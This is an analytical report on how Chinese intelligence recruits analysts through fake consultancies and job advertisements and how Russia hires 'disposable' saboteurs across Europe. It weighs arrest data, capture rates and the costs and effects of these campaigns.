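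Yeo also worked in person. He lived in the Washington area for about half of 2019, went to think-tank events and met the army officer several times. A handler then offered him more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source, and told him to ask for classified information. Yeo flew back that November, planning to ask the officer for it and reveal whom he really worked for, but the authorities stopped him at the airport and arrested him before he could.

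Yeo was charged with acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. The attribution to China is stronger than the attributions in most of the sabotage cases, because Yeo knew his handlers in person and one of them had identified himself as working for China's main intelligence unit. But the statement contains no claim that any of the three recruits gave Yeo classified material.

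### Headhunters in Parliament and thousands of job advertisements

German officials were already familiar with Yeo's method. Meyer (2017) reported a warning by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, that supposed scientists and headhunters were making attractive offers online and eventually inviting people to China, where the intelligence-gathering began. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that German government departments should speak and act more responsibly.

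In November 2025 MI5 warned Britain's Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles, under the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that similar recruiters had also approached economists, think-tank consultants and government officials, PBS reported. China's embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

It is unclear how much of the two profiles was invented. MI5 said that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, controlled the accounts, according to *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn 'headhunters'*. But The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment 'headhunters' using LinkedIn* reports that MI5 also believed the profiles belonged to "legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence officials. Both could be true if the ministry had hired real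 recruiters as intermediaries, the role Yeo played. MI5 issued the alert to disrupt the approaches, and no court has heard the evidence behind it.

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint bulletin. It blames China's military intelligence services rather than the ministry. The American version, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, describes recruitment in five steps:

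1. The recruiter advertises for a foreign policy or defence analyst and ranks the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter may ask about government contacts or, with military applicants, about their unit and base.
3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's relations with another country.
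4. The recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone he has never dealt with.

The small first task in this method is a trial report. Writing one can be legal, and analysts write reports for a living, so a recruit may find it hard to say when his consulting became spying.

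The Five Eyes agencies say recruiters have placed thousands of advertisements and are moving away from contacting people directly, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Yeo was already advertising in 2018, so the main change is the scale. Advertising also has an advantage over a message from a stranger, because job applicants expect questions about their experience. China's foreign ministry told The Record that the alleged espionage threat was "entirely fabricated" and accused the Five Eyes of spying around the world. Its statement did not address any particular advertisement or company.

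### The consultancies aimed at dismissed American officials

The Trump administration's mass dismissals in 2025 left many people with government experience looking for work. The U.S. Coast Guard warned its staff that agents from China, Russia and other countries were seeking out recently dismissed workers. In at least one case, a foreign agent had instructions to create a company profile on LinkedIn and track federal employees who had marked themselves as open to work.

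In March 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Washington think tank FDD, had found consultancies and headhunting firms that were trying to recruit former officials and AI researchers. Lesser traced them through their websites. FDD (2025) reported that all five companies in the network used the same Chinese-owned server and four shared a security certificate. Only Smiao Intelligence appeared to be real. The others had copied websites and invented customers.

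This is good evidence that one organisation in China built the sites, but it does not show that the organisation is an intelligence service. In September, Lesser's colleagues described a second suspected network, which had been running since as early as 2021, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). This second network cannot have begun as a response to the dismissals, though they gave it many more people to approach.

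On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the American authorities seized 13 websites of supposed consulting companies. The Justice Department says the operators had been creating the sites since November 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They advertised on freelance sites such as Upwork and pressed candidates for "insider" information. Lybrand reports in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* that one site carried testimonials attributed to characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*.

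The FBI's affidavit lists seven unnamed people the operators recruited. They wrote papers on subjects including Iran and US-China relations, but it is unclear whether any of them shared classified material. The operators were all abroad and denied that any foreign government was involved. The FBI believes they served China "wittingly or unwittingly", so some of them may have known no more about the final customer than their recruits did.

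Recruitment continued after the seizures. A month later FDD (2026) described similar websites, one of which listed "recent" publications with dates months in the future. FDD said the evidence did not "concretely tie" the sites to Chinese intelligence, although they fitted a familiar Chinese method. In November CNN published an investigation based on suspicious websites and interviews with 12 people the recruiters had contacted, according to Kommersant's *CNN* (2026). The targets included journalists and trade consultants. According to a summary by the Indian news site Jagran, Lesser had by then found more than 100 other web domains that worked the same way. China's embassy in Washington again rejected the accusations.

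### Serving soldiers and sailors

Korbein Schultz, an American army intelligence analyst, went much further than Yeo's recruits. According to the US Department of Justice, someone posing as a client of a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work website in 2022, soon after he received a top-secret clearance. The client asked for analyses of American military plans, particularly over Taiwan and Ukraine, and the requests became steadily more sensitive. Schultz sent dozens of military documents, including technical manuals for aircraft and missiles, for about $42,000. He also tried to recruit a fellow analyst. He was arrested in March 2024, pleaded guilty, and was sentenced in April 2025 to seven years in prison.

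Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the assault ship USS *Essex*, met his handler on social media rather than through a job offer. The handler posed as a naval enthusiast and paid him more than $12,000. Like Azrazar in Israel, Wei knew what he was doing. He told another sailor early on that the request was obviously espionage, but he carried on. A jury convicted him in August 2025.

### How many people the recruiters reach

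The official estimates are large, but they count only approaches. After studying fake profiles for nine months, the BfV said that China had contacted more than 10,000 German citizens through LinkedIn. Rodriguez (2018) incorrectly describes them as government workers. In 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online, according to FDD (2026). MI5 has not published how it reached its figure. An approach may be no more than a contact request that the target ignored, so neither figure is a good guide to how many people replied or went on to spy.

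Very few people are publicly known to have passed on secrets after such an approach. The Five Eyes bulletin says that some recruits have been prosecuted or have lost their jobs or clearances, but doesn't say how many. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) reports that the United States usually made public only one or two similar espionage cases a year in the three years before 2025. Indictments rose noticeably in 2025, but many of the offences had begun in 2024 or earlier, so the increase may partly reflect more determined prosecution.

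There are certainly more spies than convictions, partly because an agency may prefer to revoke someone's clearance quietly. Even so, most approaches probably fail.

### Where the label "disposable" stops fitting

| | Recruits for sabotage | Recruits with access to information |
|---|---|---|
| How the handler chooses them | Takes almost anyone willing who can reach the target | Ranks applicants by their likely access |
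| First task | Posters, graffiti or photographs | A trial report |
| Length of contact | Nine months for Earl, about seven for Lavrynovych | Nearly two years for Schultz |
| Pay | Usually a few hundred to a few thousand euros, often less than promised | A few hundred to several thousand dollars per report |
| What they know | Often neither the employer nor the purpose | Often believe the client is a private company, though some guess |
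| Meeting with the handler | Rare | Sometimes, possibly abroad |
| Cost to the service of an arrest | Small | Small after one report, larger once the recruit supplies secrets |

Yeo paid about as much for a report as EL offered for burning a car. EL could cheat Lavrynovych and lose little, because a car can only be burned once. An analyst can write another report next month, so the handler has good reason to pay him. A fake consultancy wants the report that follows the trial one, and would probably never get it if it failed to pay for the first.

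Recruiters for sabotage and for espionage both hide the employer, but for partly different reasons. The Russian services want to be able to deny responsibility for an arson attack. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* says that foreign recruiters may also conceal their affiliation to preserve the recruit's plausible deniability. Someone who would refuse to spy for China may be content to write for a vague client in Asia if he doesn't have to ask who the client is. The Canadian guidance adds that the recruit may later meet the clients, who are really intelligence officers, in a foreign country. This is a return to the personal contact that recruiters for sabotage do without.

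Most people who answer a fake advertisement are disposable. Yeo's handlers would have lost very little if one of his 400 applicants had gone to the FBI, and the same is true of someone who has written a single report from public sources. Recruits stop being disposable when the service wants something that only they can provide. The army officer at the Pentagon reached that point when the handler offered Yeo extra money to make the officer a permanent source. Yeo himself was not disposable either, after some 45 meetings with just two of his handlers.

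His handlers also took some care to protect him, telling him not to contact them while he was in the United States in case the Americans intercepted the messages. A recruit's access does not guarantee such care, as the graffiti assigned to the Iron Dome soldier Eliasfov suggests.

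## Who was recruited, how well they performed and how quickly they were caught

Most recruits in the British and Ukrainian cases were in their teens or twenties, but across Europe the average age of people whom investigators link to Russian sabotage is at least 30.

That figure comes from two sets of data. In ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), researchers from ICCT and GLOBSEC count 151 attacks and foiled plots between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part in them. The Moscow Times notes that they include an incident only when a completed investigation or other evidence lets them blame Moscow "confidently". In *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman, a researcher at Leiden University, studied 145 people using ordinary statistics and social network analysis, which maps who dealt with whom. His earlier draft, which covered 127 people, reached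 much the same findings.

Both teams depend on published cases, so many of the same people probably appear in both datasets. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Who the recruits were

About 95% of the 172 people ICCT studied had no formal tie to a Russian service. Only one case involved Russian operatives, and nine more involved people with some connection to the services. Dragonfly, a risk-analysis firm, found that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents it recorded before 2022 but fewer than 10% since 2024, according to Cole (2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

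The largest group in ICCT's data is people from former Soviet states who had settled in the European Union. Most were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Ukrainian is the most common nationality. Some Ukrainians came from territory Russia now occupies and heard from acquaintances from before the war who had stayed there and were working for the GRU. Kovacs, the courier in the parcel plot, also got his assignment through an old friend.

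Only 11 of the 172, or about 6%, were under 18, and another 14 were aged 18 to 21. By comparison, minors made up 26% of the recruits inside Ukraine counted by the SBU and a quarter of the people arrested by the end of April 2026 over the attacks that HAYI claimed. Latvia's security service describes the typical saboteur as a young person with a criminal record and money problems, according to *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026), a study for the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Only a minority of the people ICCT studied fit that description, though it may suit Latvia. Forty-four of them, or 26%, had a criminal record. Twelve had links to football-hooligan circles and ten to the far right.

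Several operations were organised from inside prisons. ICCT also found people convicted or wanted by Russia who suddenly disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs.

Money motivated nearly everyone. Twenty-six people, or 15%, clearly supported the Kremlin, but most of them were also willing to be paid and often received several thousand euros. ICCT cites "the group led by Dylan Earl" as an example of these supporters. This is doubtful, because the judge found that Earl acted mainly out of greed and that the other four men behind the fire did not know its purpose beforehand. If ICCT counted all five as supporters, the true share is nearer 12%.

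About half of the 172 did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there to do the job, usually for a few hundred euros, and left immediately afterwards. Many came from Moldova, Serbia or Bulgaria. In September 2025, for example, Serbian police arrested 11 people whom investigators link to a series of provocations in France and Germany, including pigs' heads left outside mosques in and around Paris.

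Roughly 90% acted with at least one other person. Schuurman's network analysis shows that the networks were hierarchical, with handlers and intermediaries between the officers and the people who acted, and were divided so that most members knew little about the rest.

The two teams differ most on how often recruits took part in more than one operation. Schuurman found that more than a third took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. According to Bryjka and colleagues, the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, published in 2025, found that 62% were involved in at least two attacks. The figures probably differ because the teams count operations differently. For example, Lavrynovych set three fires in five days for one handler, which could count as one operation or three.

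### How well they did the work

A recruit may do the job as ordered, do it badly, try and fail, never attempt it, or be stopped by the police beforehand.

| Job | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA store in Vilnius, May 2024 | Done as ordered | The store caught fire overnight and Bardadim collected his BMW |
| Warehouse in Leyton, March 2024 | Done badly | It burned, but Earl had not waited for approval |
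| Starmer's former car, May 2025 | Done badly | The car burned out, but the film lasted two seconds |
| Supplier of military equipment in Lithuania, September 2024 | Failed | The second pair of recruits could not set the equipment alight |
| Relay cabinet in Chernihiv, March 2025 | Failed | The fire only blackened it |
| Shop and restaurant in Mayfair, spring 2024 | Stopped beforehand | Police arrested Earl |
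| Courier company's building in Bucharest, October 2025 | Stopped beforehand | Polish and Romanian authorities intercepted the parcels |
| Posters in Southall, April 2025 | Never attempted | Lavrynovych refused |
| Warplane in Novosibirsk, May 2023 | Never attempted | The boys burned the grass beside it and filmed that |

The two jobs were "done badly" only by the handler's standards. The owner lost a car worth £17,500 regardless of how steadily Pochynok held the phone. Measuring performance by the handlers' complaints would therefore underestimate the harm.

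The only rough success rate available for Europe is about four plots in five. It is based on the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report. According to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025), that report covered 110 incidents, of which recruits carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. Yet Western officials told the *Financial Times* that the authorities had stopped more attacks than had succeeded.

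Both claims could be true. Only 21 foiled plots are public, so for foiled plots to outnumber the 89 attacks, the researchers would have to have missed at least 69. That is possible, because security services often keep such plots secret to protect their sources. The number missed could also be smaller, since some of the 89 attacks may not have succeeded. But officials have an interest in stressing what they prevented, and nobody outside the services can check their claim.

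Recruits did best at simple fires and worse at anything that needed timing, equipment or reliable colleagues. Polish investigators thought the explosion on the railway at Mika was probably meant to destroy a train, but it only damaged the track, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Handlers sometimes looked for a replacement after a failure. In one case ICCT describes, a recruit failed to burn a house, and the handlers then offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house.

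Some recruits seem to be becoming more capable. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, found that sabotage linked to Russia rose by 16% in the year to September 2026. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents involving explosive devices from four to 11. IISS sorts the people involved into a large group of unskilled recruits, a growing group of semi-skilled recruits who can handle explosives, and Russian officers, who take on the most important targets. The numbers are small enough that one active cell could change them, and the latest year's figures may still rise because researchers often learn of attacks only months later.

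Nobody has counted the jobs that recruits never attempted, and people who refuse have little reason to tell anyone. These are probably the most common outcome, since most people who see an advertisement for such work ignore it.

### How quickly police caught them

| Attack | Suspects | Time from attack to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Starmer fires, May 2025 | Lavrynovych | 1 day after the last fire, 5 after the first |
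| Starmer fires, May 2025 | Carpiuc | 5 days after the last fire, 9 after the first |
| Leyton, March 2024 | Earl | 21 days |
| Leyton, March 2024 | Reeves and Mensah | 29 and 30 days |
| Leyton, March 2024 | Rose and Asmena | 134 days |
| Brașov, Romania, September 2026 | Three people held abroad | At most 42 days |
| Latvian company, autumn 2023 | Three of four suspects | About a year and a half |
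| Railway at Mika, November 2025 | The two alleged bombers | Still at large 11 months later |

The Brașov fire broke out beside a plant of Romania's state arms company. By late October, Germany was holding two suspects and Poland one, according to Großwald's *Romania ties the Carfil fire in Brașov to Russian sabotage* (2026). The Latvian fire hit a company working on a defence project. ICCT dates that fire to autumn 2023 and three of the arrests to spring 2025, when the fourth suspect was already in prison for something else. Bryjka and colleagues date the attack to late 2025, which cannot be right if ICCT's arrest dates are correct.

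How quickly recruits were caught seems to have depended heavily on how seriously police took the attack at first. A fire at the prime minister's house got their full attention at once, whereas local officers treated the Leyton fire as ordinary arson for the first ten days, which gave Earl time to plan the Mayfair attacks. Even Lavrynovych, whom police caught quickly, had set two more fires after his first.

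Police made arrests fastest after the attacks that HAYI claimed. They arrested at least 44 people within about seven weeks of the first explosion, 28 of them in Britain. Dragonfly counted only 69 arrests over Russian-linked incidents in Britain, France and Germany combined between January 2022 and August 2026. The HAYI attacks came close together and the group claimed them publicly, so British counter-terrorism police could investigate the London incidents as a series. But most of these arrests had not led to charges by the end of April.

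An average of these times would make the police look faster than they are because it would leave out people they haven't caught, such as the railway suspects. It would also rise whenever investigators solved an old case, as the Latvian arrests show.

### What gave recruits away

Cameras and bystanders often led police to the first suspect, as they did with Lavrynovych and with the boys in the Chernihiv region whom a railway worker caught in the act. Physical traces helped prove the cases but did not always speed them up. Rose dropped a knife with his DNA on it and stayed free for more than four months. DNA identifies a suspect only if police have a sample of his to compare it with.

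After the first arrest, the recruit's messages were usually the best evidence, as they were against Earl and Lavrynovych. The videos that handlers demanded as proof of completion also became evidence against the people who filmed them. A recruit who deleted everything might be harder to convict, but he couldn't prove he had done the job if the handler refused to pay.

Working with accomplices increased a recruit's risk of being caught. If 90% of recruits acted with someone else, nearly everyone arrested knew at least one other suspect. The boys whom the railway worker caught named the rest of their group. Dividing the work between strangers, as the parcel plotters did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because someone has to hand over the package.

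Payment trails have mostly helped after the first arrest, by pointing to other recruits whom the same wallet paid.

ICCT suggests that recruits who travel to the target country are less likely to be caught, but that depends on where they go next. The railway suspects escaped to Belarus, while police caught Bardadim, who only moved between EU countries. Bryjka and colleagues describe a Colombian who burned a building-materials yard in the Polish city of Radom and then started a fire at a bus depot in Prague. Czech police arrested him, and he was sentenced to eight years.

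### The missing handlers

Police have identified hardly any of the people who gave the orders, and have arrested even fewer. The men behind the Privet Bot and EL accounts have never appeared in court, and Yaroslav Mikhailov, the alleged Jarik Deppa, is reportedly in Azerbaijan. Police arrested 11 members of the Serbian group but not the twelfth, who had reportedly trained them. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* identifies the recruiter Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban-born dance instructor who found at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024 while living in Russia.

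The exceptions had all left the countries that protected them. Turkish police caught al-Saadi at a hotel in Istanbul, and American agents stopped Dickson Yeo at an airport. The authorities in Bosnia and Herzegovina detained Alexander Bezrukavyi and sent him to Poland. Bezrukavyi, a 44-year-old Russian, allegedly supervised a network smuggling explosives and drone parts through Lithuania. Investigators of that network arrested 15 people and seized 6 kg of TNT. He had drawn attention in Bosnia because he was allegedly organising paramilitary training for Moldovans, which required him to be there in person, a risk that a handler working entirely by phone from Russia can avoid.

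### How many recruits are never caught?

The ICCT and Schuurman datasets include only people who have been identified. A capture rate calculated from them would be close to 100% because it would leave out recruits whom nobody has identified. A better measure is the share of attacks that led to an arrest.

The number of attacks depends on which incidents are counted. The Associated Press includes incidents that Western officials blame on Russia or its ally Belarus. Its total rose from 59 about three years into the war (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution) to 145 by December 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The earlier total included cyberattacks and propaganda, which ICCT leaves out, so 145 is close to ICCT's 151 partly by coincidence. ACLED mapped 190 damaging or disruptive events in which it suspects Russia's involvement but does not directly attribute them to it. Dragonfly counts more than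 800 incidents with a possible Russian link, many of them stray drones.

IISS offers one of the few comparisons of attacks with arrests. It recorded 29 incidents linked to Russia in Poland between October 2025 and September 2026, of which 16 (55%) led to arrests. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states, 69 for 210 in Germany, France and Britain, and none in Finland or Bulgaria, which had 24 incidents each. Its figures are harder to interpret because one incident can produce many arrests, and because the firm also counts drone, ship and cyber incidents, which have not led to arrests.

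Germany recorded 321 suspected cases of sabotage in 2025, and ICCT says investigators rarely identify the perpetrators. The Moscow Times reported that this total includes drone sightings, but Bryjka and colleagues list 1,289 drone reports separately, which suggests the total excludes them. The German figure cannot be used to calculate a capture rate for Russia's recruits, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved cases Russia ordered. Thieves, political extremists or angry employees could have committed some of them.

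An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose German police solved 20 of the 321 cases, and all 20 turned out to be Russian jobs. That leaves 301 unsolved cases. If S is the number of solved Russian cases, U the number of unsolved cases and p the share of unsolved cases that Russia ordered, then:

capture rate = S / (S + p × U)

| Share of unsolved cases that Russia ordered | Unsolved Russian cases | Capture rate |
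|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 57% |
| 20% | 60 | 25% |
| 50% | about 150 | 12% |
| 100% | 301 | 6% |

The police work is the same in every row, but the capture rate falls from 100% if Russia ordered none of the unsolved cases to 57% if it ordered one in twenty. Even if the police solved twice as many cases, 40 in all, the rate could still be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

The same uncertainty applies to Poland's 55%. If people mistook one incident for an accident or an ordinary crime for every incident IISS recorded, the rate would fall to 28%. Some of the 13 unsolved incidents may also lead to arrests later, which would raise it. In Ukraine, police said they had solved 18 of the 22 terrorist attacks they recorded in the first half of 2026, but the 22 included plots they had stopped during preparation. Police generally discover such plots by identifying someone involved, so these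 cases are likely to be solved as soon as they are counted.

Careless people are easier to catch, so the known recruits are probably more careless than the rest. People who work in groups are also easier to catch, so fewer than 90% of all recruits may have had an accomplice.

Arrest data can also overstate how often recruits are reused. Suppose each job carries a 20% chance of leaving evidence that leads to an arrest, and the police catch people only after their last job. Someone who does three jobs then has a 49% chance of arrest, compared with 20% for someone who does one. If a fifth of recruits did three jobs and the rest did one, repeat recruits would make up 38% of those arrested. That would match Schuurman's "more than a third", even though the service had reused only 20% of its recruits.

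Quick arrests have the opposite effect, because they stop a recruit before he can take another job. The gap that Kevin Riehle pointed out in The Moscow Times also has this effect, since the agents whom Russia has reused most successfully may be missing from both datasets.

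## Why states accept so many failures

If a recruit burns the wrong target, films the attack badly or goes to prison, his handler can message someone else the same afternoon. The usual explanation for why Russia keeps hiring such people is that they are cheap, their arrest exposes no officer, and many attempts make up for the unreliability of each one. On this account, even a failed attack frightens people and occupies the police, and nobody can be sure who ordered it.

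Richterova and colleagues set out the economic part of this argument in 2024. Their gig-economy thesis holds that online hiring changed sabotage in three respects, which *A new era of Russian sabotage*, from King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, lists as recruitment, cost and scale. An intelligence service no longer spends time on training, draws on a much wider pool of people and can add jobs quickly. The main aim seemed to be to raise the West's costs of supporting Ukraine and slow military supplies, and neither depends on any single arson attack.

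Grossfeld, who co-wrote that article, developed the point about scale in her report for CNA, an American research organisation. She compares Russia's method with the way internet companies met growing demand by using many cheap servers instead of a few expensive ones. The principle goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts by using more of them than the task needs. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, for instance, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be 92%.

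That calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but they often don't. One arrest can lead police to an accomplice or to everyone paid from the same wallet, and a botched fire at a warehouse may persuade the owner to hire guards. Redundancy therefore suits a service that wants fires somewhere in Europe better than one that needs to destroy a particular depot. Grossfeld accepts that such systems need careful coordination and can backfire without it.

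### What a completed job might cost

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a handler makes 200 offers and spends a quarter of an hour on each. Five per cent of people accept, and he spends another 20 hours on each of those ten recruits. Four of them complete the job and receive £1,000 each. If his time costs £20 an hour, he has used £5,000 worth of time and paid out £4,000, so each completed job has cost £2,250. In general:

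cost per completed job = P + W × (H / (A × C) + R / C)

P is the price paid, W the cost of an hour of the handler's time, H the hours per offer and R the hours per recruit. A is the share of people who accept, and C is the share of recruits who complete the job.

| Change to the example | Cost per completed job |
|---|---|
| None | £2,250 |
| The handler never pays | £1,250 |
| Half as many people accept | £2,500 |
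| The price doubles | £3,250 |
| The handler spends twice as long on each recruit | £3,250 |
| Half as many recruits complete the job | £3,500 |

The cost rises most when a smaller share of recruits complete the job, because the handler also spends 20 hours on each one who fails. The share who accept matters much less, since asking takes only a few minutes. Even in the worst row, using recruits is cheap compared with sending an officer. If an officer's capture would cost the service £1 million and the risk of capture were 5%, the expected loss alone would be £50,000 per job. On these numbers, recruits would remain cheaper until only about one in a hundred completed the job.

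The sum leaves out how other governments respond. If one completed job in a thousand provoked reprisals that cost Russia £10 million, that would add £10,000 to the cost of each job, more than four times everything else combined. The likelihood and size of reprisals could therefore matter more than any input in the table. The sum also leaves out the value of what an attack achieves, so it doesn't establish whether a fire is worth £2,250 to Russia.

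Reprisals do not affect the officer who runs the recruits, either. Grossfeld argues that the Russian services reward obedience and activity more than results and often overlook failure. KGB officers had annual recruitment quotas, and she thinks something similar probably still applies. Hiring many people also gives corrupt officers more chances to keep part of the agents' pay. She infers this from the services' history and reputation. If she is right, some failures continue because nobody inside the service suffers for them, rather than because the state has judged them worthwhile.

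### What the service loses with a recruit

Officials told the Associated Press that hiring people with criminal backgrounds means Russia doesn't have to risk trained officers. This protects officers from arrest, but their own carelessness can still expose them, as Schuurman found, and that exposure also weakens Moscow's denials. After the railway explosion at Mika, Ukraine's security service said that one of the suspects, Yevhenii I., had worked for Yury Sizov, a GRU officer.

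The case of Yevhenii I. also shows why a recruit can be worth keeping. A Ukrainian court had convicted him in his absence of plotting to burn home improvement stores, a café and a drone factory. He could still enter Poland because, according to the Polish interior minister, Ukraine had not told Poland about the conviction. A man with that experience would be harder to replace than someone who had just answered an advertisement.

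Russia often reuses its recruits, and Mark Galeotti told Shields, who writes for the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, that Moscow intends to build up their skills slowly for more ambitious operations. If so, the service loses a possible agent for those operations whenever police catch a promising beginner. Kevin Riehle says in The Moscow Times that arrests also alert counterintelligence services to Russian methods, which makes it harder to operate in a country that is already hostile. The first premise is therefore sound for a recruit's first job but weaker for later ones.

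### Fear, publicity and police time

In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says that even failed attacks create fear, drain security resources and test how governments respond. There is good evidence that they drain resources. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that Russian interference now takes up as much of the service's time as terrorism. Poland deployed 10,000 troops after the railway sabotage, although nobody had been hurt. In Estonia, a Moldovan set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant and his own arm caught fire. He and his accomplice fled through Latvia, Lithuania and Poland before police caught them in Italy.

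The claim that Russia wins even when a plot fails is hard to disprove, because every outcome would count as a success. The officials who make it also have budgets to defend. Some of the investigative work has lasting value, too. Prosecutors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have formed joint teams to investigate such attacks, which should make the next investigation easier.

Publicity can matter more than damage. RUSI describes a recruit who prepared a social media post before his attack, blaming the damage on local anger at a municipality's support for Ukraine. After two Moldovans painted Stars of David around Paris, more than a thousand bots linked to Russia spread pictures of the stars.

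These aims predate Telegram by decades. In an interview for Lux Capital's *How Russia is bringing the cost of global sabotage to zero*, Daniela Richterova said that Czechoslovakia's security service, in coordination with the KGB, had planned about 12 sabotage operations in detail by the mid-1960s. The planners wanted to weaken Western governments' resolve and public support, set NATO members against one another and delay arms production.

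### How much deniability is left

Causing fear and keeping attacks deniable partly conflict, because a government will not feel threatened by Russia over a fire it blames on faulty wiring. Grossfeld thinks uncertainty helps Moscow because people blame it for attacks it did not carry out, which adds to its reputation. But governments can also punish it for those attacks. In Paris, exposure spoiled the operation. Police caught the painters in the act, and once the Russian connection came out, the stars no longer looked like the work of French antisemites.

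Richterova doubts that investigators will be able to trace many recruits' messages back to Moscow, but governments don't always wait for that proof. Poland publicly blamed Russian intelligence within days of the railway explosion and closed the last Russian consulate in the country. The United States and Britain sanctioned Foxtrot without waiting for a court. According to RUSI, countries on NATO's eastern flank attribute attacks faster and more openly than many in Western Europe, so Russia may be better protected from blame in some countries than in others, even when the evidence is the same.

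de Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, notes that some scholars expect the decline of plausible deniability to cancel out the benefits of covert action. Rick Chersicla, a US Army strategist writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, thinks even "implausible deniability" remains useful. Few people believe the Kremlin's denials, but NATO members still find it hard to agree on a response.

In *Europe's Strategic Trap*, Iven, Mansfield and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for Western restraint, arguing that Russia's nuclear weapons deter European states from retaliating in proportion. If they are right, Russia would keep much of its protection from retaliation even if it admitted the attacks.

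A lull in the campaign suggests that Moscow doesn't rely entirely on deniability. European intelligence officials told the Associated Press that Russia had probably paused its attacks in late 2024 and early 2025 to win favour with the new Trump administration. A pause would have had little point if Washington could not tell who was responsible. But Chersicla thinks European countermeasures may also explain the decline.

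### When an amateur kills someone

More attempts also make an unplanned death more likely. If each fire had a 1% chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death in 100 fires would be 63%. Handlers abroad can't see who is inside a building, and the people they hire may not check. Lavrynovych set fire to a front door while a family was in bed upstairs. During the sabotage on the Polish railway, a train carrying almost 500 people had to stop near damaged track.

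Poland's Internal Security Agency says the Russian services accept that people may die, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). If so, a death would not be wholly unintended, but the services still would not have chosen when or where it happened. An officer at the scene could call off an attack if he saw signs that someone was inside. A state that uses disposable agents to send a signal without starting a larger conflict leaves that decision to people it barely knows, some of whom are paid only if they start a fire.

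### Did the attacks reduce support for Ukraine?

Iven and colleagues make the strongest case that Russia's campaign works. They note that nobody has recorded attacks on European states that do not support Ukraine, such as Hungary and Serbia. Their main example of success is Belgium, where the financial company Euroclear holds about €193 billion in frozen Russian assets. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed using such assets to fund a loan to Ukraine. Drones then appeared over Belgian air bases, airports and a nuclear power plant, mostly between 29 October and 9 November. In December the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, effectively blocked the plan.

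The order of events fits coercion, but Belgium had an obvious financial reason to object to the plan even without the drones. And EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, although that covered only two-thirds of its projected needs. The second case, Poland, also involves drones. Neither case shows that fires set by hired strangers changed a government's policy.

Other evidence suggests that the campaign has failed or even backfired. Grossfeld found in 2025 that most EU governments remained committed to aid and that polls showed sustained public support. Kohanets, in *Russia's Sabotage Campaign in Europe Is Strengthening Support for Ukraine*, quotes a NATO official who said in June 2026 that the attacks had brought the allies closer together. The official had an interest in saying so, and the article appeared in an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government.

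Polls are more independent evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of sabotage. Re: Russia's *A Quasi-existential Threat* reports that 76% of people in the EU saw the invasion of Ukraine as a direct threat to European security in spring 2026, and that 64% supported higher defence spending. According to the paper, Russia's attacks hardened opinion, but so did the fear that the United States would no longer protect Europe. In 15 European countries, the average share of people who regarded the United States as an ally had fallen from 22% to 11% in 18 months.

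Hostility to Russia may not help Ukraine, either. Iven and colleagues argue that attacks push governments to protect their own airports and railways with money that could otherwise have gone to Kyiv. A voter who wants more defence spending might approve of that. The argument is plausible, but confirming it would require finding a case where a government cut aid to Ukraine to pay for such protection.

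A survey experiment could test the effect on public opinion more directly by showing half of the respondents a report of a Russian-ordered fire and then comparing the two groups' support for aid to Ukraine. LMU's *Western populations endorse support for Ukraine* (2026) describes research that found clear public backing for Ukraine, with limits where people feared escalation, but that research did not test the effect of sabotage.

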